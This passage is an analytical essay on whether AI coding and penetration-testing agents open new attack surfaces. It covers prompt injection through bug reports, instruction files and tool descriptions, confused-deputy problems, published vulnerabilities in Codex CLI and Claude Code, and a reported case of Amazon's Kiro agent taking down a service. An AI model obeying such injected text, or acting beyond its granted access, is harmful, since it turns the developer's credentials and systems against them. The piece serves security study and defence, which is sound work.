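# Security of AI Coding and Security-Testing Agents: Do They Create New Attack Surfaces?

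## What these agents are and what counts as a new attack surface

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to conventional software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. A developer types a request in English, and the agent works on the project until the task is complete, often on the developer's own machine. Security-testing agents are built the same way but look for vulnerabilities, either by reviewing source code or by probing running systems. Both kinds can act on a computer, and both read text that strangers may have written. Security researchers disagree about whether this creates attack surfaces that ordinary software doesn't have.

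Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of coding assistants into generations. From 2020 to 2022, tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code. Chat assistants came next, followed from 2024 by agents with access to files, a command shell and the web. Attackers could do little to the first generation beyond poisoning the training data or manipulating the suggestions, and a programmer had to accept a suggestion before it was used. Agents can take at least some actions without that approval. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) makes much the same distinction, excluding completion features that continue the code without keeping track of a task.

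### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the conventional software around the model that supplies its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file without the harness.

A very small agent makes it easiest to see how the model and the harness work together. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents one called Ark, built for teaching and research, whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. Each pass begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at that step: a system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker), the developer's request, and a record of what has happened so far.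 If the text the model returns contains a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite", the harness checks the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the record, so the next pass starts with a longer context. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on passes.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. Text that enters at the second step is therefore still in the prompt at the twentieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation. According to *PACE* (2026), this is a security problem because outside text sits in the same context that produces actions, so something the agent only observed can redirect what it does. Codex gives each message a role (system,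 developer, user or assistant, in descending priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the text should carry and does not enforce it.

Coding agents vary widely in what they check before running a tool. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval as possible checks. Barbaste and colleagues place Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, at one extreme. Its only tool is a command shell, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. They place Codex at the other extreme, with policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox on three operating systems. A sandbox restricts which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), the command-line version of OpenHands, an open-source agent, has no sandbox at runtime, although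 the developer kit beneath it supports one. Because of these differences, a result about one coding agent may not apply to another.

### One request, and who wrote what the agent reads

Suppose a developer of a small web shop asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test expects a discounted price of 90, but the program returns 100. The model first requests a test run, then the contents of the test file and the discount function. It looks up the documentation of a rounding library and reads a customer's bug report that led to the test. Then it changes one line, runs the tests again and reports success. *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a similar range of sources for a single bug fix.

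| Text the agent reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and built-in tool descriptions | The agent's maker |
| The request | The developer |
| The project's instruction file | Anyone who can change the repository |
| Source and test files | Colleagues, outside contributors, previous owners |
| Output of the test run | Whoever wrote the tests, the program or a library that prints messages |
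| Library documentation | The library's maintainers, or anyone who can edit the page |
| The bug report | On a public project, anyone with an account |

None of the text in this example is malicious, and nothing goes wrong. But the agent takes every action with the developer's authority, even though the developer wrote only the request and perhaps some of the code. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the agent can read whatever the developer's account can read, use the credentials stored there and reach the network. The customer who filed the bug report can do none of this. Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The table in effect lists the people who might try to do this to the agent.

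One risk in the example exists with or without the model. Running a test suite executes code from the repository, so a malicious test would do the same damage if the developer ran the command by hand.

Older tools handle the same files differently. A text editor displays the characters, a linter parses the code and checks it against rules for likely mistakes, and a compiler translates the statements and discards the comments. Many editors can also run tasks that a project defines, some linters load extensions that the project names, and build systems execute scripts. But these actions must be specified in particular places and in a fixed format, so an English sentence in a comment cannot trigger them. An agent reads the comment in the same context as the user's request, and its next tool call depends on all of that context.

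### What developers attach to an agent

Most agents in daily use have more components than Ark. A tool server is a program that gives an agent more tools, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when it seems relevant. A plugin is an installable bundle of tools, skills or commands. Of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine support skills and eight support MCP. HiddenLayer, which sells security products, rightly points out that these components differ from a software library because they also bring in instructions that the agent is expected to follow.

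Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold standing guidance for a project. They often describe the software's architecture, as 72.6% of 328 public CLAUDE.md files did in a study cited by *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026). Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Codex has it, but Ark does not. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes mainstream harnesses as loading stored memory and skills into the system prompt when a session starts, so a note from an earlier session can appear among the agent's standing instructions.

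A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Some teams also run agents inside a build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, review or release code. These jobs often have stored credentials, and a stranger's bug report can start one when no developer is watching.

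### Agents that test security

A code-review agent reads a repository that does not change during the review. It can do much of its work with read access alone, but it needs more access if it also builds and runs the code. It is in a similar position to a coding agent, except that it may be reviewing the code because someone already suspects a problem with it.

An agent that probes live systems performs penetration testing, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys these systems and describes the familiar loop of observing, planning and acting. In ARACNE, the model writes terminal commands and interprets the output. PentestGPT keeps a person between the generated command and its execution. The tools include network scanners and exploit software, and the observations come from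 the target. Whoever controls the target can write its web pages and error messages and change them in response to what the agent does, while someone who writes a file in a repository cannot react to the agent this way.

### Attack surface

The idea of an attack surface predates these agents. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) formally defined the idea in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, and Manadhata and Wing (2011) published a journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric*.

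They define an entry point as a routine in the program that receives data from the environment, and an exit point as one that sends data out. A channel is a means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket. An untrusted data item is persistent data, such as a file, that an entry point reads or an exit point writes. The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. The set M contains all the entry and exit points, C all the channels, and I all the untrusted data items.

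Simply counting the members would mislead, since a routine that runs with administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one that does not. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each resource r a ratio:

der(r) = damage potential of r / effort needed to use r

They estimate damage potential from a routine's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type, and effort from the access rights that an attacker must first acquire. Adding up the damage-to-effort ratios separately for routines, channels and data items gives the measure ⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩. A large value means that any bugs in the program will probably take an attacker less effort to exploit and do more harm, not that the program has many bugs. The measure is for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers, so it isn't suited to comparing an agent with a compiler.

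The definition's terms fit agents well. A file-reading tool is an entry point, a shell is both an entry and an exit point, the connection to a tool server is a channel, and instruction files and stored memories are untrusted data items. Its treatment of data is less suitable. Manadhata and colleagues judge damage potential by data type, so a file scores higher than a Windows registry entry because only the file can contain executable code. A bug report in plain English should therefore score close to zero. But if an agent with a shell acts on the report, the attacker can do anything the shell allows, and still only has to open an account. How often agents act on such text can only be determined by experiment.

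Recent work on agents uses "attack surface" more loosely. *Risky-Bench* (2026) counts any interface through which an adversary can influence an agent's behaviour during execution, whether or not damage follows. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the medium- and high-risk tools visible to the agent at each step, with a second version that weights them by risk. Both versions measure what an agent could do, but not who can supply its input. Two agents with identical tools would score the same even if one read only its owner's files and the other read public bug reports. The older definition is more useful here because it includes entry points and attacker effort.

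### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection, the weakness at the centre of the dispute, got its name in 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that it happens when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The injection is direct when the attacker types into the system's own input, and indirect when an attacker without access to the system writes something that it will later process. David C's example of an indirect attack is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

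For a coding agent on a developer's machine, indirect prompt injection is the serious threat, because a user who injected instructions directly would be attacking their own machine. The distinction between direct and indirect injection blurs in a build pipeline, where the harness may pass a stranger's bug report to the model as the task itself. It also blurs with instruction files. Ark's system prompt includes an instruction to follow workspace guidance, so an agent that obeys a hostile instruction file is treating the file as the harness presented it. The mistake is trusting whoever wrote the file, rather than confusing data with an instruction.

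Neither form is the same as insecure code that a model writes. A model can write a login page with a vulnerability even when no attacker is involved and nothing it read was malicious. That flaw belongs to the attack surface of the finished program, and code review and testing are the natural remedies. The two problems overlap when an attacker uses injection to get a backdoor written into a project, which Maloyan and Namiot count among attackers' objectives, though in that case the flaw is deliberate.

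### Three senses of "new"

People who say that agents have a new attack surface may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A "new attack surface" may mean new entry points, places where an outsider's data can get in that earlier software did not have. Reading an agent's design is usually enough to establish this, as long as it is clear which earlier software the agent is being compared with. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) labels eight entry points in the research on attacks and sets the user's prompt apart because chatbots already had it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists properties that stateless language models lack, including that a payload can stay dormant for weeks before it takes effect. That is true, but stateless models are a weak comparison, because ordinary web applications also store data,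 and malicious content has long been able to sit in their databases until someone opens an affected page.

The second, stronger claim is that agents have a new kind of weakness, one whose mechanism has no counterpart in ordinary software. New entry points can lead to old kinds of flaws. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hybrid surface that combines failures of the model with traditional flaws. They cite a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws, a familiar type of bug that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine, across 11 frameworks. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* also notes that some risks, such as faulty authentication, overlap with those of other software. A fair test of whether a weakness is new in kind is to ask what an attacker could still do if engineers had fixed every conventional bug in the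 harness.

Or the claim may be that known remedies do not remove the weakness. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, in which input to a website runs as a database command, by keeping the database engine from ever treating the input as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent remedy, because a model has no built-in division between instructions and data. This claim has to be argued separately from whether the weakness is new in kind, since an old kind of weakness could resist its usual remedies in a new setting and a new kind could be easy to fix.

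David C thinks injection may be a permanent problem, but still recommends conventional limits on what the system can do once an injection succeeds. If an agent has no credentials and no network access, a hostile bug report might still steer it into a bad edit, but the agent could not send the developer's passwords anywhere.

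## The view that the weakness is new in kind

Even if engineers fixed every conventional bug in a coding agent's harness, a stranger could still write a sentence in a bug report that led the model to request a tool call the developer never wanted. The harness would carry out the call correctly, and no component would have malfunctioned. The case for a new kind of weakness rests mainly on this possibility. David C makes the most careful version of that case by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, the older weakness it most resembles.

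### How a database keeps data out of its commands

Suppose the small web shop lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless programmer builds the database query as a single string, joining the fixed text of an SQL command, an opening quotation mark, whatever the customer typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database's parser uses the punctuation to tell commands from values. A customer who types a quotation mark in the right place ends the value early, and the parser treats the rest of what they typed as SQL. That customer may then be able to read or delete other people's orders.

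A parameterised query sends the two parts separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go. The database parses this command, which fixes what it will do: return the rows in one table where one column matches one value. The surname goes into the placeholder afterwards, and the database never parses it. If someone enters a surname made up of SQL keywords, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works without anyone recognising the attack, so it also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

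David C groups cross-site scripting (where a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors' browsers) with buffer overflows. In both, a system executes data it should only have stored or displayed, and the best remedies keep data separate from code.

### One stream of tokens

A language model has no parsing step of this sort. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

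p(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The model receives the system prompt, the developer's request and the bug report as one sequence of tokens, and it runs the same computation over all of them. The harness can mark where the report begins, but the marks are tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as training has made the model respond to them. A developer also can't put the report in a placeholder that the model never interprets, because the agent has to understand the report to fix the bug. Maloyan and Namiot make the general point that these models are both useful and vulnerable because they can follow instructions in ordinary language.

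The single stream doesn't settle the question, though. A compiler also receives a source file as one stream of characters, but it can discard the comments because its designers gave it an exact rule for where a comment starts and ends. A model could in principle learn an approximate rule of this kind from the marks in its input, so experiments are needed to show whether current models have.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the answer in the models' internal activations. They wrapped each passage of web text in the marks for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They then trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations which marks surrounded a passage. Because the wording was identical across roles, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marks.

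The researchers next ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" with the correct marks and 83% with all marks removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85% for "reasoning" and only 2% for "user". The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended almost entirely on style.

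That detailed example comes from one small open model, but Ye and colleagues also connect the confusion to actual attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reached their goal) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but in a separate test, when they reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

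The models did better against standard injections, in which a web page contained a fake user command. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, these succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues think this is because the models have memorised what common attacks look like. They point to other studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks (attacks revised with knowledge of the defence until they work) succeeded nearly every time against models with excellent benchmark scores. If they are right, the models work as filters and, unlike parameterised queries, can miss unfamiliar attacks.

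### Could a future model have two channels?

David C's doubts about a complete remedy concern current models. Researchers have already proposed designs that separate instructions from data, including ASIDE and instructional segment embedding, both of which *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) cites. The argument so far does not prove that every such design must fail.

Maloyan and Namiot go further than David C and call the attack surface inherent in the architecture. They compare models with conventional computers, where keeping programs and data in one memory made buffer overflows possible. But the comparison weakens their claim, because processor designers later added protections to that shared memory, which shows that an architecture can gain a boundary it did not start with. David C cites memory tagging in ARM processors as a remedy that enforces separation.

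A better reply to the hope for two channels is that separating commands from data would protect an agent less than it protects a database. The customer's bug report said that the price should be 90, and the agent was right to base its edit on that statement. Even if a model never obeyed a command in its data channel, a hostile customer could file a false report that the login check turns away valid customers, and the agent might loosen the check. Maloyan and Namiot have a category for requests that a text implies but does not state.

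However, a human maintainer could fall for the same false report. A model with a reliable boundary could still be deceived by a plausible lie, but that problem is old. The claim that the weakness is new in kind therefore applies only to the models now in use, and it would no longer hold if someone built the boundary.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, not as a form of code injection. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating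 system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since a user could have a legitimate reason to send output to that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. He traces the fault to the compiler, which "serves two masters", its own installation and the user, but could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular write.

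His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The system gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. The code that writes debugging output uses only the user's capability, so it cannot reach the billing records unless the user already could. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. Chu notes that agents still lack formal security models like those cryptographers have for protocols.

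Hardy's story weakens the thought experiment about fixing every conventional bug. His compiler had no coding error either, so attacks that need no bug are not new. The difference is in how the problem can be fixed. A programmer could find the line that wrote the statistics and the line that wrote the debugging output, and attach the right capability to each. An agent has no such lines because one model chooses every tool call from the whole context. If it has one capability for reading private files and another for posting to a public page, a stranger's text can influence how it uses both. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

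People can be confused deputies too. A clerk who pays a forged invoice has mistaken an outsider's text for an order from the company, and fraudsters copy the company's style for much the same reason that attackers imitate a user's phrasing. Ye and colleagues compare applications to people, who treat a manager's request to transfer money as routine and a stranger's as dangerous, but the clerk's mistake shows that people also judge a source by its style. A clerk who has doubts can phone the manager on a line the fraudster doesn't control, whereas most of what an agent looks up returns as more text in the same context. The comparison with office fraud is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim about software, because engineers were used to programs that nobody could persuade.

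Document macros look like a better counterexample because they are software, but they can be separated from the text around them. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and opening an ordinary-looking letter could run one. Because macros are code in an identifiable part of the file, an office program can disable them and still display the letter. Disabling the English in a bug report would leave the agent with nothing to work on.

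### Which attacks have conventional counterparts

The argument so far concerns one mechanism, but attacks on agents come in many forms. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and sorted the attacks along three axes.

The delivery vector is the attacker's way in. It may be the user's input, outside material such as a repository file, or the protocol that connects an agent to its tools. Modality is the form of the attack. Besides plain text, it includes images that contain instructions and attacks that work through the meaning of code, such as edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged but alter what the assistant does with it. Propagation is how the attack continues, if it does. It may end with a single action, persist by changing the agent's settings, or spread to other repositories through proposed changes. A sentence in a bug report that makes an agent upload one file is indirect,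 textual and single-shot. A sentence that instead made the agent turn off its approval prompts, which request the user's consent before the agent acts, would be persistent.

The review's totals are unreliable. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the list of contributions gives 31 and 12. The abstract also dates the studies from 2021 to 2026, but the methods section limits the search to 2024 and 2025. The categories are still useful, and many of them closely resemble conventional ones.

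| Attack in the review | Nearest conventional counterpart | What is different for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting or redirecting traffic to a tool server | The same attacks on other network services | Very little |
| A tool with a name close to a trusted one | Look-alike packages in software registries | The model may be the one choosing the tool |
| A tool that changes after the user approves it | A malicious software update | The change may be only to wording |
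| Altered settings or startup scripts | Ordinary malware that survives a restart | The agent makes the change itself |
| Instructions in a repository file or web page | A malicious script saved on a website | Plain language is enough |
| Instructions in a tool's description | No close counterpart | Conventional programs do not act on descriptive prose |
| Implied requests, or edits that keep a program's behaviour | No close counterpart | The attack depends on how the model interprets meaning |

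Most of the routes in, and most of the ways to persist or spread, are therefore old. Only the attacks that work through the meaning of a text have no older counterpart. The review's semantic category doesn't consist only of new attacks, however, because it also includes logic bombs (code that looks safe and later does harm), which are familiar from conventional malware.

Chu classifies attacks by layer because, he argues, lists of attack types don't show a designer where to put a control. A string of characters tuned against a model's weights and a poisoned document in the agent's memory could both count as "adversarial inputs", yet they need different defences. His seven layers are the foundation model, its planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem, and governance. He also sorts attacks into four classes by when the harm follows the planting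 of the attack: at once, later in the same session, in a later session, or after a delay not bounded by sessions. If an agent obeys a sentence as soon as a tool returns it, the attack belongs to tool execution with no delay. If the agent stores the sentence and obeys it six weeks later, the attack belongs to memory, across sessions. Chu's scheme is better than Maloyan and Namiot's for deciding where to look for an attack, though theirs better describes how an attack travels.

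Chu supports the case for novelty mainly with a concept he calls "principal trust inversion". An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and least to its environment. In practice, text from the environment enters the agent's planning as if it were authoritative. Chu goes too far when he says that this one fault explains every attack he surveyed at the tool-execution layer. Elsewhere he says "nearly all", and the layer includes agents that trust the right person, their operator, and break into other people's software on that operator's orders.

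He also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only its own layer and that the attack leaves traces only in the other, so the conclusion nearly restates the assumptions. Many of the attacks he describes cross several layers.

Chu is inconsistent about what is new. He says three of his examples, including poisoned memory and malicious tool servers, have no direct analogue in traditional software security. Later he compares the delayed use of a poisoned memory to time-delayed SQL injection, and poisoned packages to the well-known SolarWinds and XZ Utils supply-chain attacks. These comparisons are more convincing than his earlier claim. Chu also assigned all 116 papers to their layers himself, and no one else checked his classifications, so his counts are better evidence of where researchers have worked than of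 where agents are weak.

### Where the figure of 85% comes from

The best-known figure in Maloyan and Namiot's review is that adaptive attacks succeed against leading defences more than 85% of the time. They call the review a meta-analysis, but it does not weight studies that measure the same outcome or estimate how much they vary, as a meta-analysis usually does. They ran no replication experiments and took their figures mainly from three sources that measure different things: a benchmark of tool-server attacks, a catalogue of vulnerabilities in AI code editors, and a study by Nasr and colleagues of how well defences resist adaptive attacks.

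The review's figures for adaptive attacks don't agree. Its table of six detection systems gives bypass rates from 78% to 93%, and three of the six do not exceed 85%. Another passage gives a success rate above 90% for all twelve defences in the same study. The headline number may come from the unweighted average of the six rates, which is 86%, but it would then be an average over only six products in one study.

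The review also uses "85%+" for the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform in the tool-server benchmark, *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and the code editor Cursor, running each attack 15 times. An attack type that always worked on one platform and never on the other two would count in full towards such a figure, although it succeeded in only a third of attempts. The three platforms also ran different models, so the results cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Chu cites the review as if it had tested coding agents itself and found success rates of 50% to 80%.

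The results for each platform are more informative than any pooled number. Yang and colleagues found that their prompt injection attack never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor. Zero successes in 15 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence, and the result applies only to the attack they tried. It doesn't show that Claude Desktop had a boundary like the one in a parameterised query. But a difference that large does mean that the attack's success depends heavily on each product's design and training, even though the underlying mechanism is shared. The attacks that worked on all three platforms were mostly conventional attacks on the protocol and the host software.

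## The view that these are ordinary software flaws

Most of the published vulnerabilities in products built on language models are types that security engineers already knew. Some programs pass untrusted text to a command shell without neutralising it, check file paths carelessly, or load a project's settings without asking the user. Some never check whether a file has changed since they accepted it, and many run with more privilege than they need. Engineers had remedies for all of these flaws before coding agents existed, and none of the remedies depends on teaching a model to tell instructions from data.

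People who hold this view claim that conventional flaws account for most of the actual security problems with agents, so a company that wants safer agents should put its effort into ordinary secure engineering. They can still accept that prompt injection exists. The public record of vulnerabilities is the obvious place to test their claim.

### What the advisories contain

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub Security Advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Each advisory describes a vulnerability in an open-source package and gives the affected versions, a severity rating and usually one or more classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

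The researchers selected advisories by searching for words such as "llm", "openai", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp". The matches affected 133 packages, which they sorted by hand. They judged 84 packages, with 226 of the advisories, to be built around language models, meaning they would lose their purpose without them. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as vector databases, that often appear in language-model systems. The other 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models.

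The full set contained 99 different weakness classes. These were the ten commonest:

| Weakness class | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Outside input becomes part of code that runs | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside input changes a command sent to another component | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | The program rebuilds stored objects from data it should not trust | 22 |
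| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Outside input changes a command to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | An attacker's script reaches other visitors' browsers | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) | Certain inputs make a text search extremely slow | 14 |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | A user can claim unlimited memory or other resources | 12 |
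| Uncontrolled consumption (CWE-400) | A user can exhaust the system's resources | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Outside input changes a database command | 11 |

None of the ten is specific to language models. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of implementation flaw and concluded that these projects mostly inherit established ones. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, had an unsafe deserialization flaw. In spacy-llm, a language-processing library, an attacker could insert code into a prompt template, and the template engine would run it. About two-thirds of the advisories had a severity rating of high or critical.

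CWE classes describe how the code failed, but not whether a model contributed to the attack. Shifat and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that affected packages built around language models or often used with them. Two annotators independently matched each advisory to the 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They placed 37 of the advisories in more than one category.

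| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | Most frequent CWE class (count) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission) | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None above 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocation without limits (5) |
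| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None above 3 |

The sample contained no cases of the two remaining categories, system prompt leakage and misinformation. The large supply chain figure is hard to interpret because the category includes any compromised model, tool or dependency.

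The prompt-injection cases best support the view that these are ordinary software flaws. In 13 of the 18, the annotators also found improper output handling or excessive agency. In one advisory, an attacker's text influenced the arguments of a tool call, and the software passed them unchecked to a component that executed them. Strict checks on the arguments could have blocked the command even if the model had followed the attacker's text completely.

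The study is weaker evidence about coding agents than about language-model software in general. Its packages include model servers such as vLLM and Ollama and frameworks such as LangChain, and Shifat and colleagues didn't report coding agents separately. The individual records are more informative about coding agents.

### Whether the attacks needed the model

A vulnerability in Codex CLI, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-61260, did not depend on any decision by the model. According to TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*, the security company Check Point found that a repository could redirect Codex to configuration stored in the repository itself. As soon as Codex started, it launched whatever tool servers that configuration listed, without validation or an approval prompt, and the commands ran with the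 developer's privileges.

Codex also didn't recheck the configuration later, so an attacker could get a harmless version accepted into a project and replace it afterwards. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0 by blocking the redirection. The flaw was unsafe configuration loading with a missing integrity check, and a text editor that ran a project's tasks without asking would have the same problem. The attack didn't use hidden instructions, although Andrew Bolster of the security company Black Duck, quoted by TechNadu, explains the flaw as an example of agents reading them. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 gives a more accurate explanation, blaming defaults that assume trust.

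Claude Code has had similar flaws. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Claude Code leak reveals critical command injection vulnerabilities* describes three in how the tool handled environment variables, file paths and authentication helpers. They were recorded together in 2026 as CVE-2026-35022. At least the environment-variable flaw was in conventional command-lookup code that the model does not control. BeyondMachines advises developers to review changes to Claude Code's settings file as carefully as changes to code, which is sound advice for any tool whose settings can specify a program to run.

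Two earlier records for Claude Code are less clear-cut. The agent was supposed to stay inside the folder where the developer started it. Versions before 0.2.111 enforced this by checking whether a path began with the same text as that folder's path, so an agent confined to a folder called "shop" could also reach a neighbouring folder called "shop-private" (CVE-2025-54794). In versions before 1.0.20, an error in parsing commands let an untrusted command run without the approval prompt (CVE-2025-54795). Both are familiar programming mistakes, and Anthropic fixed them with ordinary patches.

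But according to the public records, an attacker had to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context to exploit the parsing error reliably. The model then had to act on that text by requesting the file or command. A correct path check would have blocked the request, and an outsider would have had no obvious way to reach the faulty check if the model had ignored the text. It makes little sense to call either failure the "real" cause, though only the faulty check had a patch that engineers could write in an afternoon and test exhaustively.

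The model played a larger part in a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, another coding agent. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a 2026 record of a flaw in the function that finds a project's documents for the agent. The published exploit used an AGENTS.md instruction file to execute commands. Like Codex, the product trusted a file from the repository, but this file contained prose and was harmless unless the model followed it.

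Many of the bugs are ordinary software flaws, and in the Codex case an ordinary flaw explains the whole attack. But the model can still matter when the bug is conventional. A vulnerability record can accurately describe a faulty path check and still leave out how the attacker's request reached that check.

### Breaches blamed on access control

Some practitioners make the same case using actual breaches. The blog Tech Trenches discusses the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. According to Binance, one engineer had installed a tampered copy of an AI coding tool in June, and another ran malicious code in September as part of a fake job interview. In October the attacker used an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer to take over two other engineers' machines. One of those machines held a token that could deploy software, and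 the attacker used it to reach the service that signed transactions.

The blog post calls the internal tool's excessive access "an old problem with a new label". It interprets two other incidents the same way. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took down a cost-reporting service in one region in December 2025, and Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. In April 2026, a compromised AI tool from another company had permission to access the account of an employee at the web-hosting company Vercel.

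He admits that he is generalising from a handful of cases. He also admits that Binance published its account before the independent review and didn't explain how the June infection led to the October theft. A bigger problem is that none of the three incidents, as he describes them, depended on an agent obeying a stranger's text, and Kiro's outage involved no attacker. The incidents are good evidence that broad access makes an accident or a break-in worse, which David C also believes, but they can't show how often an attacker could redirect an agent with such access.

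### How the catalogue classifies prompt injection

The absence of prompt injection from the most common classes means little, because reporters don't file every case under its own heading. One reason is that the catalogue connects prompt injection with command injection. MITRE at first included prompt injection only as an example under CWE-77, the command-injection class, then created a separate entry, *CWE-1427*, dated November 2024. That entry covers prompts built from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.

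The new entry, CWE-1427, is still a subtype of CWE-77, so labeling a prompt injection CWE-77 is correct but broader than necessary. Shifat and colleagues' annotators identified 18 advisories as prompt injection, and five of them carried CWE-77. The researchers listed every pairing of an OWASP category with a CWE class that occurred at least four times. Prompt injection with CWE-1427 wasn't on the list, so at most three of the 18 carried that label, although it was available throughout the period they studied.

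Indirect injection, the kind that matters most to coding agents, fits CWE-1427 less well. MITRE warns in its usage note that a different class may be needed when a prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection, but it doesn't name that class. Someone reporting that an agent obeyed a hostile bug report could reasonably choose CWE-1427, the command injection entry, or an entry about accepting untrusted data.

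Actual records show how uneven the choices are:

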